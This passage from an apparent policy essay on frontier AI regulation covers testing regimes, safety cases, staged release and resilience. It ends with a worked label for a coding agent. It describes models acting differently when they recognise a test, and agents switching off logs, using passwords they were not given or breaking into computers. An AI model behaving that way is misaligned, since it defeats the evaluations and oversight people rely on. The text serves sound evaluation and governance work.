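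Delay can also do harm. In Thailand, regional graders missed far more sight-threatening disease than the classifier did. A regulator who kept the classifier out of clinics until every assumption was certain would have left patients with the worse test. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar complaint about resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

### Who should judge?

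Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the approval criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Lorica would rather apply existing laws to AI within each industry. This is practical in medicine, where a regulator can define a chatbot's intended use and test the chatbot against it. But no industry regulator is obviously responsible for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer during a software exercise.

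*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) opposes a regulator under White House control and favours independent standard-setting and auditing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing something similar, a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision. Such a body could probably hire experts and revise its tests faster than a government agency could, but the companies could have too much influence over tests of their own products. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that a FINRA-style regulator's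 effectiveness will depend on design choices being made now.

The American government already has a voluntary testing system. Executive Order 14409 creates a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government asks developers for access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation recommends adding assessments by federally funded research centres that don't depend on AI companies for money.

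CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) that officials finished the framework for these tests in August but had not published it as of September. Secrecy has some justification, since a detailed cyber test could help attackers. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar exception to their own publication rule. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the framework's assumptions. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would also exempt lower-cost open models. Those models may be less capable, but if their weights are public, nobody can recall them after a mistake.

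### Safety cases and staged release

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a stated use. One early kind argues that a model lacks the skills to cause serious harm, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cites a template by Goemans and colleagues for making this argument about cyberattacks. OpenAI could not make that argument for GPT-6 Astra, which reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A safety case for such a model has to rely on safeguards, monitoring or the model's good behaviour. Evidence of good behaviour is harder to get, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

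A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence, so its conclusion doesn't have to depend on a single test. Its weakness is that the developer usually writes it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules, including the European Commission's, already require companies to give their reasons for releasing a model. A regulator can challenge a reason more easily than a score, provided it has experts who can do so.

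Staged release provides evidence that no pre-deployment test can, because it measures failures among real users. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to trusted partners first, at the US government's request, and released it to the public on July 9. A limited release can reveal failures that occur in ordinary work while few people are exposed to them. But trusted partners are unlikely to include criminals, so for deliberate misuse, W between the first stage and the public release could be infinite. A month without incidents among partners would then be weak evidence of what attackers will manage later.

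### Preparing for failures

Kapoor and colleagues want society to rely less on the safety of each model. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them. Resilience means society's ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as stronger critical infrastructure and tools for detecting AI-generated content. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued earlier for this kind of preparation alongside controls on how developers build and release models.

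This position has an advantage where tests are unreliable. A hospital that has fixed a flaw in its network is protected against attacks through that flaw, whether or not any evaluation predicted them. The fix also protects against attacks that use open-weight models or models from developers who ignore the rules.

Resilience is unequal, however. Places with the fewest specialists have the most to gain from AI but are least able to absorb its errors. Preparation also takes time, and some harms would be too large or too sudden to recover from. Kapoor and colleagues therefore include model alignment among their defences.

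### A label for 3,000 clean runs

A developer that announces only that its coding agent took no harmful action in 3,000 test runs has not stated which uses the result covers or how often the agent might fail in them. Williams and colleagues stated which conversations their own forecasts covered, and they suggest that developers publish such forecasts, and later checks of them, in the reports that accompany new models.

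A buyer would need more facts to turn the announcement into a usable claim. In this invented example, the agent attempted 300 real tasks ten times each, making up the 3,000 runs, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task. The agent recognised 60 of the tasks as tests. The automated grader caught 80% of the harmful actions that researchers had planted to check it. No type of task should become more than three times as common in use as in the test.

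| Adjustment | Calculation | Upper limit on harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 3,000 | 0.10% |
| Drop the 60 recognised tasks | 3 / 2,400 | 0.13% |
| Allow for repeated attempts | 3 / (2,400 / 1.9) | 0.24% |
| Allow for actions the grader missed | 0.24% / 0.8 | 0.30% |
| Allow for a different mix of tasks | 0.30% × 3 | 0.89% |

The limit is now about 0.9%, or one run in 110. A company that used the agent 10,000 times a month could see as many as 89 harmful actions a month without contradicting the test. The developer could have lowered the limit to about 0.47% with the same number of runs by trying 3,000 different tasks once each, assuming the agent recognised the same share of them.

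A label for the agent, like the label on a medical device, could then read as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Fixing reported bugs in a company's own software, without internet access, while an engineer approves each change |
| Version | The exact model, instructions, tools and safeguards in the test; any change requires a new test |
| Harmful action | Changing files outside the task, using a password the task did not provide, or switching off a log |
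| Limit | At most 0.9% of runs, with 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | The agent fails as often on each type of task in use as in tests it doesn't recognise; no type becomes more than three times as common; the grader catches at least 80% of harmful actions |
| Not covered | Users who try to cause harm, internet access, and other kinds of work |
| Monitoring | Engineers review 1,000 random runs a month; 15 or more harmful actions lead to a new test, and a single severe one suspends use |

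The number 15 is based on the 0.9% limit. If the true rate were 0.9%, 1,000 runs would contain nine harmful actions on average, and 15 or more only about 4% of the time. Finding 15 or more in one month would therefore be good evidence that the label is wrong.

The company can check the mix of tasks in its own records, and the developer can retest the grader with new planted cases. The share of tests the agent recognised is much harder to establish, because different ways of measuring recognition give very different answers. If the agent had silently recognised 270 of the 300 tasks instead of 60, the limit would be about 7%, and the test record would look the same.
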